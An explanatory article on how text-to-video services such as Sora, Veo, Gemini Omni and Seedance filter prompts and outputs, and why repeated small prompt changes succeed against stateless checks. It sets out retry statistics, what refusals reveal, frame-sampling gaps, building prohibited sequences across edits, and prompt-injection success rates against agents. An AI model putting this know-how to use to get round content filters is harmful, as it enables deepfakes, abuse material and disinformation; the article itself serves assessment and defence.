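# Repeated prompt changes and the safety filters of text-to-video generators

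## How text-to-video services check a request

A text-to-video generator is an AI system that turns a written description, the prompt, into a short video, now usually with sound. Most people use a hosted service, where they type a prompt into an app, the company's computers make the video, and the app plays it. These companies forbid some uses, including sexual content involving minors, intimate imagery of people who have not consented, graphic violence, hateful material, and deceptive videos of real people. Automatic filters enforce most of these rules, and they usually judge each request separately.

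A user whose prompt is refused or only partly successful can change it a little at a time and resubmit it after each change, a practice called iterative prompt adjustment. How well this works depends on what the service checks, when it checks, and whether it keeps a record of earlier attempts.

OpenAI has given the most detailed public account of such checks, first for its video generator Sora in December 2024 and again for Sora 2 in September 2025. Both products have since closed, but the two documents remain the best guide to how the parts of a service work together.

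### How a prompt becomes a video

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the first Sora as a diffusion model. Developers build such a model by adding random noise to real videos and training it to remove the noise. To generate a new video, the model starts from something that looks like television static and removes a little noise at each of many steps. The prompt guides every step. OpenAI trained Sora on videos with long, detailed captions, which is why its output follows the user's wording fairly closely.

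Sora compresses a video into a smaller numerical form, then cuts that form into patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, processes the patches of many frames together. This helps a person who walks behind a tree look the same when they come out the other side.

Text-to-video generators start from random noise, so the same prompt can produce a different video each time. Services therefore check both the prompt and the video, because the prompt alone doesn't determine what the video will show.

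### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks Sora for a video of an old fisherman mending a net on a harbour wall at dawn. OpenAI lists the parts of its system but does not specify the exact order of every step. A typical sequence is as follows.

The service first runs the request through a prompt filter, which checks the text, images or clips that a user submits before the service generates anything. Sora's prompt filter was a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories such as "violence" or "none of these", and it handled text, images and video. The fisherman prompt passes this check. If the user had also uploaded a photograph as seed media (an image or clip used as the starting point for the new video), the classifier would have checked that too, and more strictly than it checks text. OpenAI refused to animate an image if a separate classifier estimated that a person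 in it was under 18.

The service next checks the request against a blocklist, a list of forbidden words and phrases. Blocklists take little compute and are predictable, but they don't account for context, so a word triggers the same response in a history lesson as in a threat.

A language model then rewrites the prompt, partly because a fuller description gives a better video. For example, it might give a fisherman a woollen cap and specify the light. The rewriting also helps enforce the service's rules. OpenAI's version removed the names of public figures, gave people specific attributes, described branded objects in generic terms, and intervened when a user asked for the style of a living artist. Because some requests go through in altered form, a count of refusals understates how often the safety system intervenes.

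Generating a video takes long enough for a slower, more careful check to run at the same time without delaying the user. OpenAI used this time to run a customised version of its GPT language model, which looked for deceptive content and material belonging to third parties. Each call to the model included the uploads, the text prompt and the output. A harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can together make a prohibited request, which separate checks would miss.

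An output filter then checks the finished video, its frames or its sound before the user sees it. Sora's output classifiers covered sexual content, minors, violence and misuse of a person's likeness. They checked still frames, two per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. For a 20-second video, the longest Sora made, that meant 40 frames for child safety and 20 for election content. When the child-safety classifiers flagged a video as unsafe, the service withheld all of it.

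If no safety check flags a problem, the service delivers the clip. OpenAI added a visible moving watermark by default and attached metadata in C2PA, an industry format that records where a file came from. Clips intended for Sora's public gallery had to meet a stricter standard.

Sora 2 kept this outline and changed the last check most. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company ran its safety models on the prompt, and then on the video's frames, a transcript of its sound and a written description of its scenes. It also added a reasoning monitor, a model trained to work through OpenAI's content policies and apply them to the finished video. While a conventional classifier gives a frame a score, a reasoning model can consider the picture, the dialogue and the written rule together, which helps when the picture and dialogue are each harmless alone. OpenAI presented this stage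 as a safeguard in case a user had already got past the prompt checks.

OpenAI also ruled out some kinds of request instead of scoring them. At launch, Sora 2 did not turn one video into another or make videos of public figures from text, and it blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature for sharing their likeness. OpenAI did not publish the new output filter's thresholds or how many frames per second it examined.

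### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier returns a score, say between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated likelihood that the content breaks a rule. The company picks a threshold, and the service blocks any content that scores at or above it.

Filters can make two kinds of error. A missed violation is prohibited content that gets through because it scores below the threshold. A false refusal is a blocked request or video that breaks no rule. Both occur because the scores of permitted and prohibited content overlap. For example, a boxing match or a war documentary can score higher for violence than a clip that breaks the rule.

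Lowering the threshold can only add requests to the blocked group, so missed violations fall or stay the same, while false refusals rise or stay the same. Raising it has the opposite effect. The table shows this for a hypothetical service that receives 10,000 requests, 200 of which break a rule.

| Threshold | Violations missed (of 200) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,800) | Share of all blocks that were correct |
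|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 24 | 98 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 294 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 980 | 17% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches six more violations but adds 686 false refusals. That trade-off is plainly not worth making for a swear word, but most people would accept it for the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI's choices followed this logic. In the company's own test, Sora's under-18 classifier caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children but also flagged 323 of 1,050 drawn or animated ones, which the rules allowed in non-sexual scenes. When a text prompt referred to a minor, OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to sexual, violent and self-harm content in the output.

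The last column of the table shows precision, the share of blocks that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how rare violations are, so a published figure means little unless the mix of content tested is also known. Nearly a third of the images in OpenAI's under-18 test showed realistic children, and precision on live traffic, which has a different mix, will probably differ.

Adding more filters also involves a trade-off, because each one can catch prohibited requests that the others miss but can also block harmless requests. For Sora 2, OpenAI reported the share of unsafe material blocked and the share of benign material allowed through in each content category, and all the figures were between 94 and 100 percent. To reduce both kinds of error at once, a company needs a better classifier or more information for the classifier to use.

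### What Google publishes

Google's account is less detailed, and it differs between products. For Veo, a video generator that it offers to businesses, Google Cloud describes the filters from the customer's side. The service checks prompts, including input images and videos, against a list of harm categories. If the input fails, the customer gets an error message. If an output fails, the service leaves it out, so a customer who asked for four videos may receive three.

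Some refusals carry a numerical support code, and the documentation links the codes to twelve categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, celebrities, children and third-party content. Customers can configure some of the filtering. The codes therefore often let a developer tell which rule a request triggered. OpenAI does not promise this in its two system cards. The documentation does not describe the kind of model that does the checking, the number of frames it examines, the thresholds, or how often the filters make mistakes.

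Google has published less about the filters for Gemini Omni, its newer family of models for making and editing video. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), describes them only as "advanced production filters". It adds that Google uses an invisible watermark called SynthID, that specialist staff and automated systems tried to break the safeguards before release, and that Google is holding back the model's ability to change what a person in a video says. Vercel, which gives developers access to Omni through its own platform, tells customers that the safety filters apply to both prompts and generated video and vary by region.

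Some users have noticed the lack of explanation. *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that a request for a green cinematic colour grade on an ordinary video was instantly refused for harmful content. This looks like a false refusal, and the user suspected a known bug. In another post, *Unexplained Rejections of Simple Video Edits by Gemini Omni Flash*, a user complained of having no way to tell a safety block from a technical limit or a random fault. Two forum posts can't show how common such refusals are, but they illustrate a problem with leaving them unexplained. A user who can't tell why a request failed has an innocent reason to reword it and try again, which from the outside looks much like probing the filter.

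### The services that matter in late 2026

OpenAI shut the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Other companies could still build Sora 2 into their own products through OpenAI's API, but *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products due for retirement, set 24 September as the end date for that access and gave no replacement. A later version of the list, with notices up to 10 November, no longer includes the video API among upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with a closure on schedule.

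Sora may return in another form. In October 2026 the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), OpenAI is in talks with a startup whose founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who once led the Sora project. The startup would adapt the model into a tool for filmmakers, and OpenAI would take a stake. By mid-October there was no deal, and the two sides had not settled whether the startup would receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. This matters for safety because most of the checks described in OpenAI's system cards ran outside the model, on OpenAI's own service, so a new owner of the weights would have to build or license its own checks.

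Video generators now produce longer clips. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), a summary of a November ranking, puts standard clip length at 15 to 30 seconds, treats built-in sound as a baseline, and places at least one open-weights model among the top three for quality. Anyone can download an open-weights model and run it without an account, prompt filter or output filter. The discussion of moderation below covers only hosted services.

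Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November. It makes and edits clips of up to 15 seconds. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that users can revise a video over several turns of conversation. Subscribers to Google's top plan get the model in the Gemini app, and free users can try some of it in Google's Flow and Vids. The Chinese technology site DoNews reported in *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* that the model immediately reached the top of two rankings in the Arena, where people vote on outputs.

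DoNews also tested four Chinese systems: Kling 4.0, from the video company Kuaishou, which opened fully on 15 October; Seedance 2.5, from TikTok's parent ByteDance; Vidu Q4 Preview; and Wan 3.0. It compared how reliably they produce a usable clip, based on how well they follow instructions and match source material, how fast they are, and how often they fail, but it did not assess their filters.

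ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the July post that launched Seedance 2.5, has a similar emphasis. Its three headline features are 30-second clips that users can extend over several rounds, more precise editing, and reference material of up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips per request. A prompt filter for this service has to judge the text along with up to 50 files in any combination, and the headline features don't explain how ByteDance does this. For both Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5, an assessor would need to ask the company which checks run, on what material, and with what error rates, as OpenAI reported in its system cards.

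### Checks with and without a record

For iterative prompt adjustment, the most important property of a filter is whether it uses earlier requests. A stateless check evaluates each request on its own, so if a user is refused and sends a near copy a minute later, the check treats the near copy as new. A stateful check also uses a record of earlier requests, so the refusal could count against the second attempt. The record may cover a single conversation or working period, which makes session-level moderation possible, or the whole life of an account.

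As OpenAI's system cards describe them, its filters mostly check each request independently of earlier ones. Even the customised GPT filter, which drew on the most information, used the uploads, prompt and output, and OpenAI did not mention earlier requests among its inputs. In one clear exception, Sora 2 applied tighter thresholds to every later generation from an uploaded image or video in which a classifier had detected a possible minor. That record was attached to the file and did not track how often the user had tried. Separately, OpenAI used automation and human review to look for patterns of misuse and penalise users.

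Google's developer guide to Omni 1.1 Flash advertises "stateful video editing", in which each instruction builds on the previous video and an identifier links the turns. "Stateful" here describes the generator. A generator can keep the whole history of a conversation while its filter checks only the latest instruction. Neither the Omni model card nor the Veo documentation makes clear whether Google's filters work this way.

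## Why repeated attempts succeed against separate checks

Before releasing Sora in December 2024, OpenAI asked outside testers in nine countries to try to break its safeguards (red-teaming). Between September and December, they tested more than 15,000 generations while OpenAI was still changing the filters. They tried text prompts, uploaded media and Sora's editing tools, covering sexual content, violence, self-harm, illegal content and disinformation.

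Over many attempts, the testers worked out what tended to trigger a refusal and worded later prompts to avoid it. Eventually they would use the most concerning video they had obtained as seed media and build on it to reach prohibited content that they could not get from any single prompt. OpenAI used the results to adjust its prompt filter, blocklists and classifier thresholds. It did not report how many attempts each result took, so its account does not show how often persistence worked.

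Repeated attempts can succeed by luck, because some pass where similar ones fail, or by learning, because a user who sees the result of one attempt can improve the next. Luck and learning usually occur together, but they have different consequences for anyone trying to measure or improve a filter.

### Luck

Suppose that each attempt at a prohibited video has probability p of getting through every check, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. The probability that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

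1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the service stops 95 percent of attempts, p is 0.05, and 14 attempts give about a 51 percent chance of at least one success, while 45 give about 90 percent. If it stops 99.7 percent, p is 0.003, and a 50 percent chance takes about 231 attempts. When p is small, the number of attempts needed for a 50 percent chance is roughly 0.69 divided by p, so a filter that lets through a tenth as many attempts makes the user try about ten times as many times. That may make most people give up, but success remains possible at any fixed p above zero.

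Repeated attempts succeed partly by chance, because the generator can turn the same prompt into one video that the output filter blocks and another that it passes. A fixed prompt filter will normally give identical text the same score every time, so resubmitting it unchanged doesn't help at that stage, but changing the wording can change the score.

Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested Sora 2 for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They asked it for a video of each of 20 false claims then spreading online. Sora 2 made 11 on the first attempt. When it refused, they reworded the prompt up to twice, which brought the total to 16. With p at 0.55, the formula predicts about 18 successes within three attempts. A gap of two means little in a test this small, but success rates in larger tests also tend to fall below the formula's predictions, often by a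 long way.

The value of p may also change over time. In the same test, one wording that produced a video on 10 October failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October. OpenAI may have tightened a filter in between, or the first success may have been luck.

### Where the formula fails

The formula describes one goal with one value of p. Published tests usually report an average over many goals, which is not enough to predict how well retrying will work.

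A filter that always lets through 5 percent of prohibited goals and always stops the rest has an average pass rate of 5 percent. So does a filter that gives every attempt at any prohibited goal a 5 percent chance of passing. Retrying doesn't help against the first filter, because a goal that fails on the first attempt will always fail. The table compares these two hypothetical filters with one that lies between them.

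| How the filter treats different goals | Goals achieved after 1 attempt | After 14 attempts | After 45 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal passes 5% of the time | 5% | 51% | 90% |
| A tenth of goals pass 32% of the time, the rest 2% | 5% | 32% | 64% |
| A twentieth of goals always pass, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A test that allowed one attempt per goal could not tell these filters apart. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain that an evaluator should estimate the chance of success within k attempts separately for each goal, then average the results. If p, the chance of success on one attempt, varies between goals and attempts at each goal are independent, putting the overall average of p into the formula always gives too high a result for two or more attempts. This is because the easy goals tend to succeed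 early, so later attempts are mostly at the hard ones.

The best figures for comparing one attempt with many come from prompt injection against text-based AI agents. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, in the hope that the agent will obey them. The target is different from a video filter, but the statistical question is the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts against a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, compares several models on a set of hidden instructions that had worked against other models. It also describes tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The table compares some of these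 results with what the formula predicts from the average for one attempt. The results shown are for models without added safeguards, unless the developer's public service included them.

| Model and test | Average success per attempt | Attempts per goal | Formula's prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
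| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | 40 of 40 scenarios | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |

The formula overestimates every result, and the gap for Opus 4.5 is far wider at 100 attempts than at ten. The last row is closest to the filter that always passes a few goals and never passes the rest. Its rate of 0.54 percent over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in one scenario. The other 13 scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts each.

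Differences between goals probably explain most of the gap, but the attempts in the 200-attempt tests were also not independent. An attacker that keeps returning to a bad idea fails repeatedly for the same reason, which also concentrates the successes in a few scenarios.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how differences between goals shape the overall curve. They used data from repeated attempts to get chatbots to answer 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average over all requests fell much more slowly, because a minority of requests had tiny chances of success and made up a growing share of those still failing.

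If the values of p for different goals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of goals still blocked after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10 percent after nine attempts and 1 percent after 99. If every goal instead had a p of 0.5, the same average, only 0.2 percent would remain blocked after nine. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share still blocked eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b at 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve that share. One model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, didn't follow this pattern because every goal was reached within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard goals to slow the decline.

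This partly helps video services, because some prohibited goals may be blocked so well that ordinary persistence won't succeed. The number of successes would then level off sooner than the formula suggests. But testers can't easily tell a goal that never passes from one that rarely does. A goal with a 1.5 percent chance of passing per attempt would fail in all 200 independent attempts about one time in 20.

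The number of goals in a test also matters. In an example with 20 simulated tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of about 0.073. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025, which made the result look about three times as precise as it was. Testing 20 prohibited goals many times gives good evidence about those goals, but much less about untested ones.

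### What users learn from refusals

The formula also assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. That is reasonable for someone who rewords prompts at random, but OpenAI's testers used earlier refusals to choose what to try next.

When p changes from one attempt to the next, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k). Suppose a user starts with a 1 percent chance and learns enough to add one percentage point each time. After 14 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 67 percent, compared with 13 percent without any learning. Real learning won't be this steady, and some refusals will mislead the user, but even modest improvement can matter more than the number of attempts.

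Each verdict helps the user rule out some explanations of how the filter works. A plain yes or no carries at most one bit of information, enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so ten answers can separate at most 1,024. In practice they separate far fewer, because many verdicts are predictable. If a user is already 95 percent sure that a prompt will fail, a refusal adds little information, and the verdict carries only about 0.29 bits on average.

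More detailed refusals can give the user more information. Google's support codes for Veo distinguish twelve categories, and learning which of twelve equally likely categories applies provides about 3.6 bits. This creates a conflict for designers of these services, because the explanation that helps an honest customer fix a false refusal also helps someone else find out which rule is blocking their request. Hiding the reason doesn't remove all feedback, since the user can still see whether the request passed.

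A finished video shows the user which parts of the prompt the model followed, which it ignored, and how close the result came to the goal. A partly successful video can therefore be more useful to a persistent user than a refusal, even if the video breaks no rule.

People learn from this kind of feedback even when no filter is involved. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) studied users of the image generator Midjourney over about five weeks in early 2023. They sorted 169,620 prompts into 107,051 threads, each containing one person's attempts to create one image. In threads with at least ten prompts, later prompts tended to be longer and include more of the stock phrases that users believe improve a picture. Some of this change came from users adding missing details, and some apparently came from users adapting to the language that worked best with Midjourney.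 The model stayed fixed throughout, so only the users adapted.

A stateless filter puts the user in a similar position. Unless the company updates it, the filter is the same at the fortieth attempt as at the first, while the user has seen 39 results. NewsGuard's test of Sora 2 is consistent with this explanation but too small to confirm it. Five of the nine claims that failed at first succeeded after one or two rewordings, which could be due to learning or luck.

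### How small changes add up

If a user replaces every word of a ten-word prompt, one at a time, each version shares nine words with the one before it, but the final version shares none with the original. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method of sorting prompts allowed the same gradual change. It put two consecutive prompts in one thread if they shared more than 30 percent of their combined vocabulary, and it never compared either of them with the first prompt in the thread, so the last prompt in a long thread could be quite different from the first.

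A filter never blocks exactly what the rule forbids, so a user can make a series of small changes to a prompt to search for a version that the rule forbids but the filter allows. Each change tests another point near the boundary. Gradual change doesn't by itself defeat a stateless check, which will refuse the last prompt if it would have refused the same prompt at the beginning.

Small changes have a second advantage when each video builds on the last one. Most of the scene is already in the seed media, so the new prompt may only ask for a slight change, and a filter that reads only the text has very little to judge. An output filter still checks the complete result, as does a prompt filter that examines the seed media, so this approach works only if those checks also miss something.

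Keeping the best result also makes unlikely combinations much easier to reach. As a harmless example, suppose the creator of the video of a fisherman mending his net wants four details exactly right, and each has a 10 percent chance of appearing in any one video. If the chances are independent, an average of one video in 10,000 will have all four. If the creator can get one detail right, keep it, and then work on the next, getting all four takes an average of 40 videos. Real generators don't preserve everything between versions, so the reduction will usually be smaller. Still, this helps explain how OpenAI's testers could use seed media to get results that a single prompt couldn't produce.

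### Adjusting, splitting and ordinary revision

Someone who iteratively adjusts a prompt keeps asking for roughly the same thing, while someone who splits a goal into parts makes several different requests that each look harmless and then combines the results. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for chatbots in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, and describe each verdict in an iterative search as giving the user a single bit of information.

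Adjusting a prompt and splitting a request exploit different weaknesses. In the simplest kind of adjustment, the successful request still contains the whole prohibited goal, so a perfect check on single requests would stop it. With splitting, it may be that no single request breaks a rule, so even a perfect check of this kind could pass every part. Adjusted prompts also tend to resemble one another, while the parts of a split request may seem unrelated unless someone works out what they are for. A user can combine the two practices. Building on seed media has features of both, because each step is a small adjustment but the prohibited result may appear only after several steps.

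Both are harder to recognise because legitimate creators work in much the same way. OpenAI's Sora 2 prompting guide, *Crafting a successful video prompt*, told users to expect different results from the same prompt and to "be prepared to iterate". It advised them to make controlled changes one at a time and, when a result was close, to keep it as a reference and describe only what they wanted to change. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* similarly told developers that small, focused edits preserved more of the original video and were less likely to introduce visible faults.

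An observer who didn't know what the video showed could mistake these instructions for a description of what the red-teamers did. The number of requests doesn't distinguish the two groups either. More than 300 early users, most of them invited as artists and other creative professionals, made over 500,000 requests to Sora in the nine months before its release. That averages roughly 1,700 requests each, and the total is more than 30 times the number of generations OpenAI reported for its whole red-teaming effort.

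A long series of attempts at one result may be a better clue, at least for images. Midjourney threads in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data averaged only 1.58 prompts, and 0.6 percent of threads had ten or more. That was still 645 threads from one public channel in about five weeks, and the longest had 77 prompts. Video users may well revise at a different rate, since each attempt takes longer and usually costs more.

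The user's goal and the service's responses are more informative than the number of attempts. A filmmaker who changes the lighting 20 times is asking for videos that the rules allow. Someone who wants a prohibited video will more often get a run of refusals and keep pursuing the same goal. But a run of refusals can also be innocent if the filter keeps rejecting something as harmless as Omni's refused colour grade.

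## What video adds to the problem

Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past a filter in much the same way for chatbots, image generators and video generators. But a video is harder to check than a picture, because a clip can break a rule even if every frame in it looks harmless. Video tools also encourage users to build each request on the last result. However, videos cost more and take longer to make, which slows down anyone who needs many attempts.

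### Violations that no single frame shows

A simple way to check a video is to run still frames from it through an image filter. OpenAI did this for child safety on Sora, partly with a classifier it had built for its image generator, DALL·E. The method suits anything a still picture can show, such as nudity or a hate symbol.

Checking individual frames works less well when the violation depends on order or movement. Separate stills of a hand, a wallet and a café table could come from a clip of someone leaving a wallet behind or of someone stealing it. A still of a hand beside a face could come from a slap or a caress. Sound can also change what a picture means. Footage of a polling station and a voice reading out a date are each harmless alone, but together they could tell voters the wrong day to vote. A transcript would help a filter here, though it wouldn't reveal whether the voice imitates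 a real official.

Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built the safety benchmark *T2VSafetyBench*, a fixed set of prompts for testing text-to-video models and a method for judging the results. They studied the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, surveyed dozens of AI safety practitioners, and sorted the risks into four categories with 14 aspects.

| Category | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Content safety | Pornography; borderline pornography; violence; gore; disturbing content |
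| Legal and rights-related | Public figures; discrimination; political sensitivity; copyright and trademark infringement |
| Societal | Illegal activities; misinformation and falsehoods |
| Temporal | Sequential action; dynamic variation; coherent context |

Some of these aspects are broader than many services' rules. Political sensitivity, for example, includes derogatory depictions of political figures, which would cover much ordinary satire. A video can therefore count as unsafe under the benchmark even if it breaks none of the rules of the service that made it.

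Miao and colleagues use "temporal risk" to mean that each frame may look harmless while the whole sequence conveys something inappropriate. In sequential action, the continuous movement is inappropriate even though stills of it are innocent. In dynamic variation, something turns into something else over time, such as a man eating a burger who suddenly becomes a pig. In coherent context, elements become harmful when they follow one another, as when a billboard shows a swear word in two halves.

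A temporal violation could also be violent, obscene or defamatory, because temporal risk describes how a violation appears, while the other categories describe what it is. None of the 14 aspects covers sound. This gap is larger now than it was in 2024, when most generators made silent clips.

The benchmark's prompts came from collections of real users' requests, from GPT-4 and from existing attacks on image generators. Miao and colleagues captured one frame per second from each video, had GPT-4 rate the frames as a set, and compared its ratings with human ones. GPT-4 could detect changes between frames this way, but not an event that started and ended between two samples, so its ratings may miss some temporal violations. Miao and colleagues also suggested that weaker generators could look safer only because they couldn't produce the harmful sequence, so the risk from such sequences should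 grow as models improve.

### Short events and sampled frames

If a filter examines one frame per second, and a prohibited event lasts 0.4 seconds and occurs at a random moment, the filter has a 40 percent chance of sampling the event, because the event covers 40 percent of the one-second gap between samples. At two frames per second, the gap is half a second and the chance rises to 80 percent. In general, a filter that takes r samples per second has a probability of r × L of sampling an event that lasts L seconds, and is certain to sample any event that lasts at least 1/r seconds.

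Sora's published sampling rates were also one and two frames per second. The classifier must also recognise what a sampled frame shows. If it does so 90 percent of the time, the chance of catching the event falls from 40 to 36 percent at one frame per second, and from 80 to 72 percent at two.

A filter that checks only sampled frames leaves most of a video unexamined. Google's Omni 1.2 Flash produces 24 frames per second, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory's summary of Google's documentation. A filter sampling one frame per second would therefore examine 15 of the 360 frames in a 15-second clip. The same event can also occur at different moments in videos generated from the same prompt, so sampling adds to the role of chance in repeated attempts.

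Checking more frames takes more compute and can increase false refusals. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000, and a single flag blocks the video, a filter that checks 15 frames will wrongly block about 1.5 percent of harmless clips. A filter that checks 60 frames, or two per second of a 30-second clip, will wrongly block about 5.8 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent. The real increase would be smaller because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to get the same result.

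A filter could check all 360 frames separately and still miss the wallet theft, because it never compares one frame with the next.

### Requests that build on earlier clips

Most video services let users start from existing material, which the new prompt doesn't have to describe. In Sora, users could change parts of a video with remix, keep and extend its best section with recut, and merge two videos with blend. The storyboard let them place descriptions, images or clips at different points on a timeline.

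The creator of the fisherman video can ask Sora to make the man look older without mentioning a fisherman, net or harbour. The same words could be harmless with one clip and prohibited with another.

OpenAI's testers tried these tools on publicly available images, AI-generated images and Sora's own output. They found gaps in input and output filtering, and OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger classifiers to stop people from turning harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake videos. OpenAI treated images and videos of real people as a particular risk and planned to let only some users upload them at first.

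Conversational editing makes small successive changes the normal way to work. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, a developer guide to version 1.1, explains that users can adjust the lighting or swap the background "without re-describing the entire scene". It recommends short instructions and suggests adding "Keep everything else the same" to protect the rest of the video. To extend a clip, a developer can send "Continue the scene." Prompts written this way reveal very little on their own.

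Google also encourages users to make several versions. Its August announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, promotes a sample app that makes three or four low-resolution drafts, "varying one thing at a time", for the user to compare.

Seedance 2.5 applies the same approach to longer videos. At 30 seconds per round, a three-minute video takes six rounds. ByteDance Seed designed the model to keep the characters, setting and pacing consistent between rounds. In its demonstration, the company uses a label in the prompt to refer to the earlier clip and asks for another 30 seconds with the same characters, scene and sound effects.

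Temporal risk can then span several requests. Two segments that are harmless separately may form a prohibited sequence when joined, just as two frames can, and a service that checks each new segment separately could miss it. Google's guide does not specify whether its output filter examines the whole extended video or only the new part. Omni 1.1 used the last ten seconds of a clip as context when extending it. After one ten-second extension, that context no longer included the opening scene, so a filter limited to the same ten seconds would miss it too.

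In version 1.1, Google restricted what users could upload and edit. Users couldn't upload images of certain recognisable people, and clips uploaded for editing could last at most ten seconds. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK couldn't edit or extend uploaded videos, though they could edit and extend videos that Omni had made. These limits make it harder to misuse footage of real people, but they do much less to prevent misuse through a series of edits that starts from a generated clip.

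### What each attempt costs

A persistent user has to pay for most videos, wait for them, or both. Google charged developers about $0.10 per second for Omni video at 720p until November, when it cut the price by 30 percent (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). According to TrustList, the new rates are about $0.07 per second at 720p and $0.023 at the lower resolution of 360p, with no free tier. Google also doubled the rate limits for paying developers, so they can send requests faster.

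ByteDance opened a cheaper version of its model, Seedance 2.5 Flash, to developers on 15 November. It costs about $0.15 per second at 720p, roughly a third less than the full model, according to 葉 (2026), in *字節跳動開放平價影片模型 API 生成成本大砍逾三成*. ByteDance claims that Flash is also almost twice as fast. A ten-second clip from the American video company Runway cost $1.20 to $2.88, depending on the subscription, according to GenCost's *Runway Pricing (December 2026)* (2026), which is based on official rates checked on 4 December.

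The table applies these prices to the attempt counts calculated earlier. If the filters stop 95 percent of attempts, a user needs 14 attempts for an even chance of success and 45 for a 90 percent chance. If they stop 99.7 percent, the user needs 231 attempts for an even chance. The table assumes that the user pays for a ten-second clip on every attempt.

| Model and setting | One clip | 14 attempts | 45 attempts | 231 attempts |
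|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni 1.2 Flash, 360p | $0.23 | $3 | $10 | $53 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p | $0.70 | $10 | $32 | $162 |
| Seedance 2.5 Flash, 720p | $1.52 | $21 | $68 | $351 |
| Runway Gen-4.5, Max plan | $1.20 | $17 | $54 | $277 |
| Runway Gen-4.5, Standard plan | $2.88 | $40 | $130 | $665 |

Costs like these may put off someone who is just curious, but most of them are small for a fraudster who expects to make money from the video. Price also matters more when the filters are good. With Omni at 720p, an even chance of success costs $10 if the filters stop 95 percent of attempts and $162 if they stop 99.7 percent. The true cost could be lower if a service charges only for finished videos, because the user would then lose only a little time when a prompt is refused before generation.

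Free quotas can slow people down more than prices do. Google gives every user of its Flow app 50 credits a day. Omni 1.2 uses one credit per second at 360p and three at 720p, so a free user can make five ten-second clips a day at the lower resolution or one at the higher. Making 45 low-resolution attempts would take nine days. People without a subscription may also be unable to generate videos between about 2 and 5 p.m. UTC, when demand is highest. Runway's free plan includes a one-time allowance of 125 credits, enough for one ten-second clip.

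Subscribers can make far more clips. Google's $200 plan adds 25,000 Flow credits a month, enough for 2,500 ten-second clips at 360p. Ultra 20x subscribers can also make clips of up to eight seconds with another model, Veo 3.1 Lite, without using credits if they accept lower priority.

The Gemini app has a different kind of limit. Since May 2026, Google has based each user's allowance on the computing power their requests use. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap, and video uses it up faster than ordinary chat does. Google describes the limits for paid plans as multiples of an unspecified standard limit, so an assessor can't convert them into a number of attempts.

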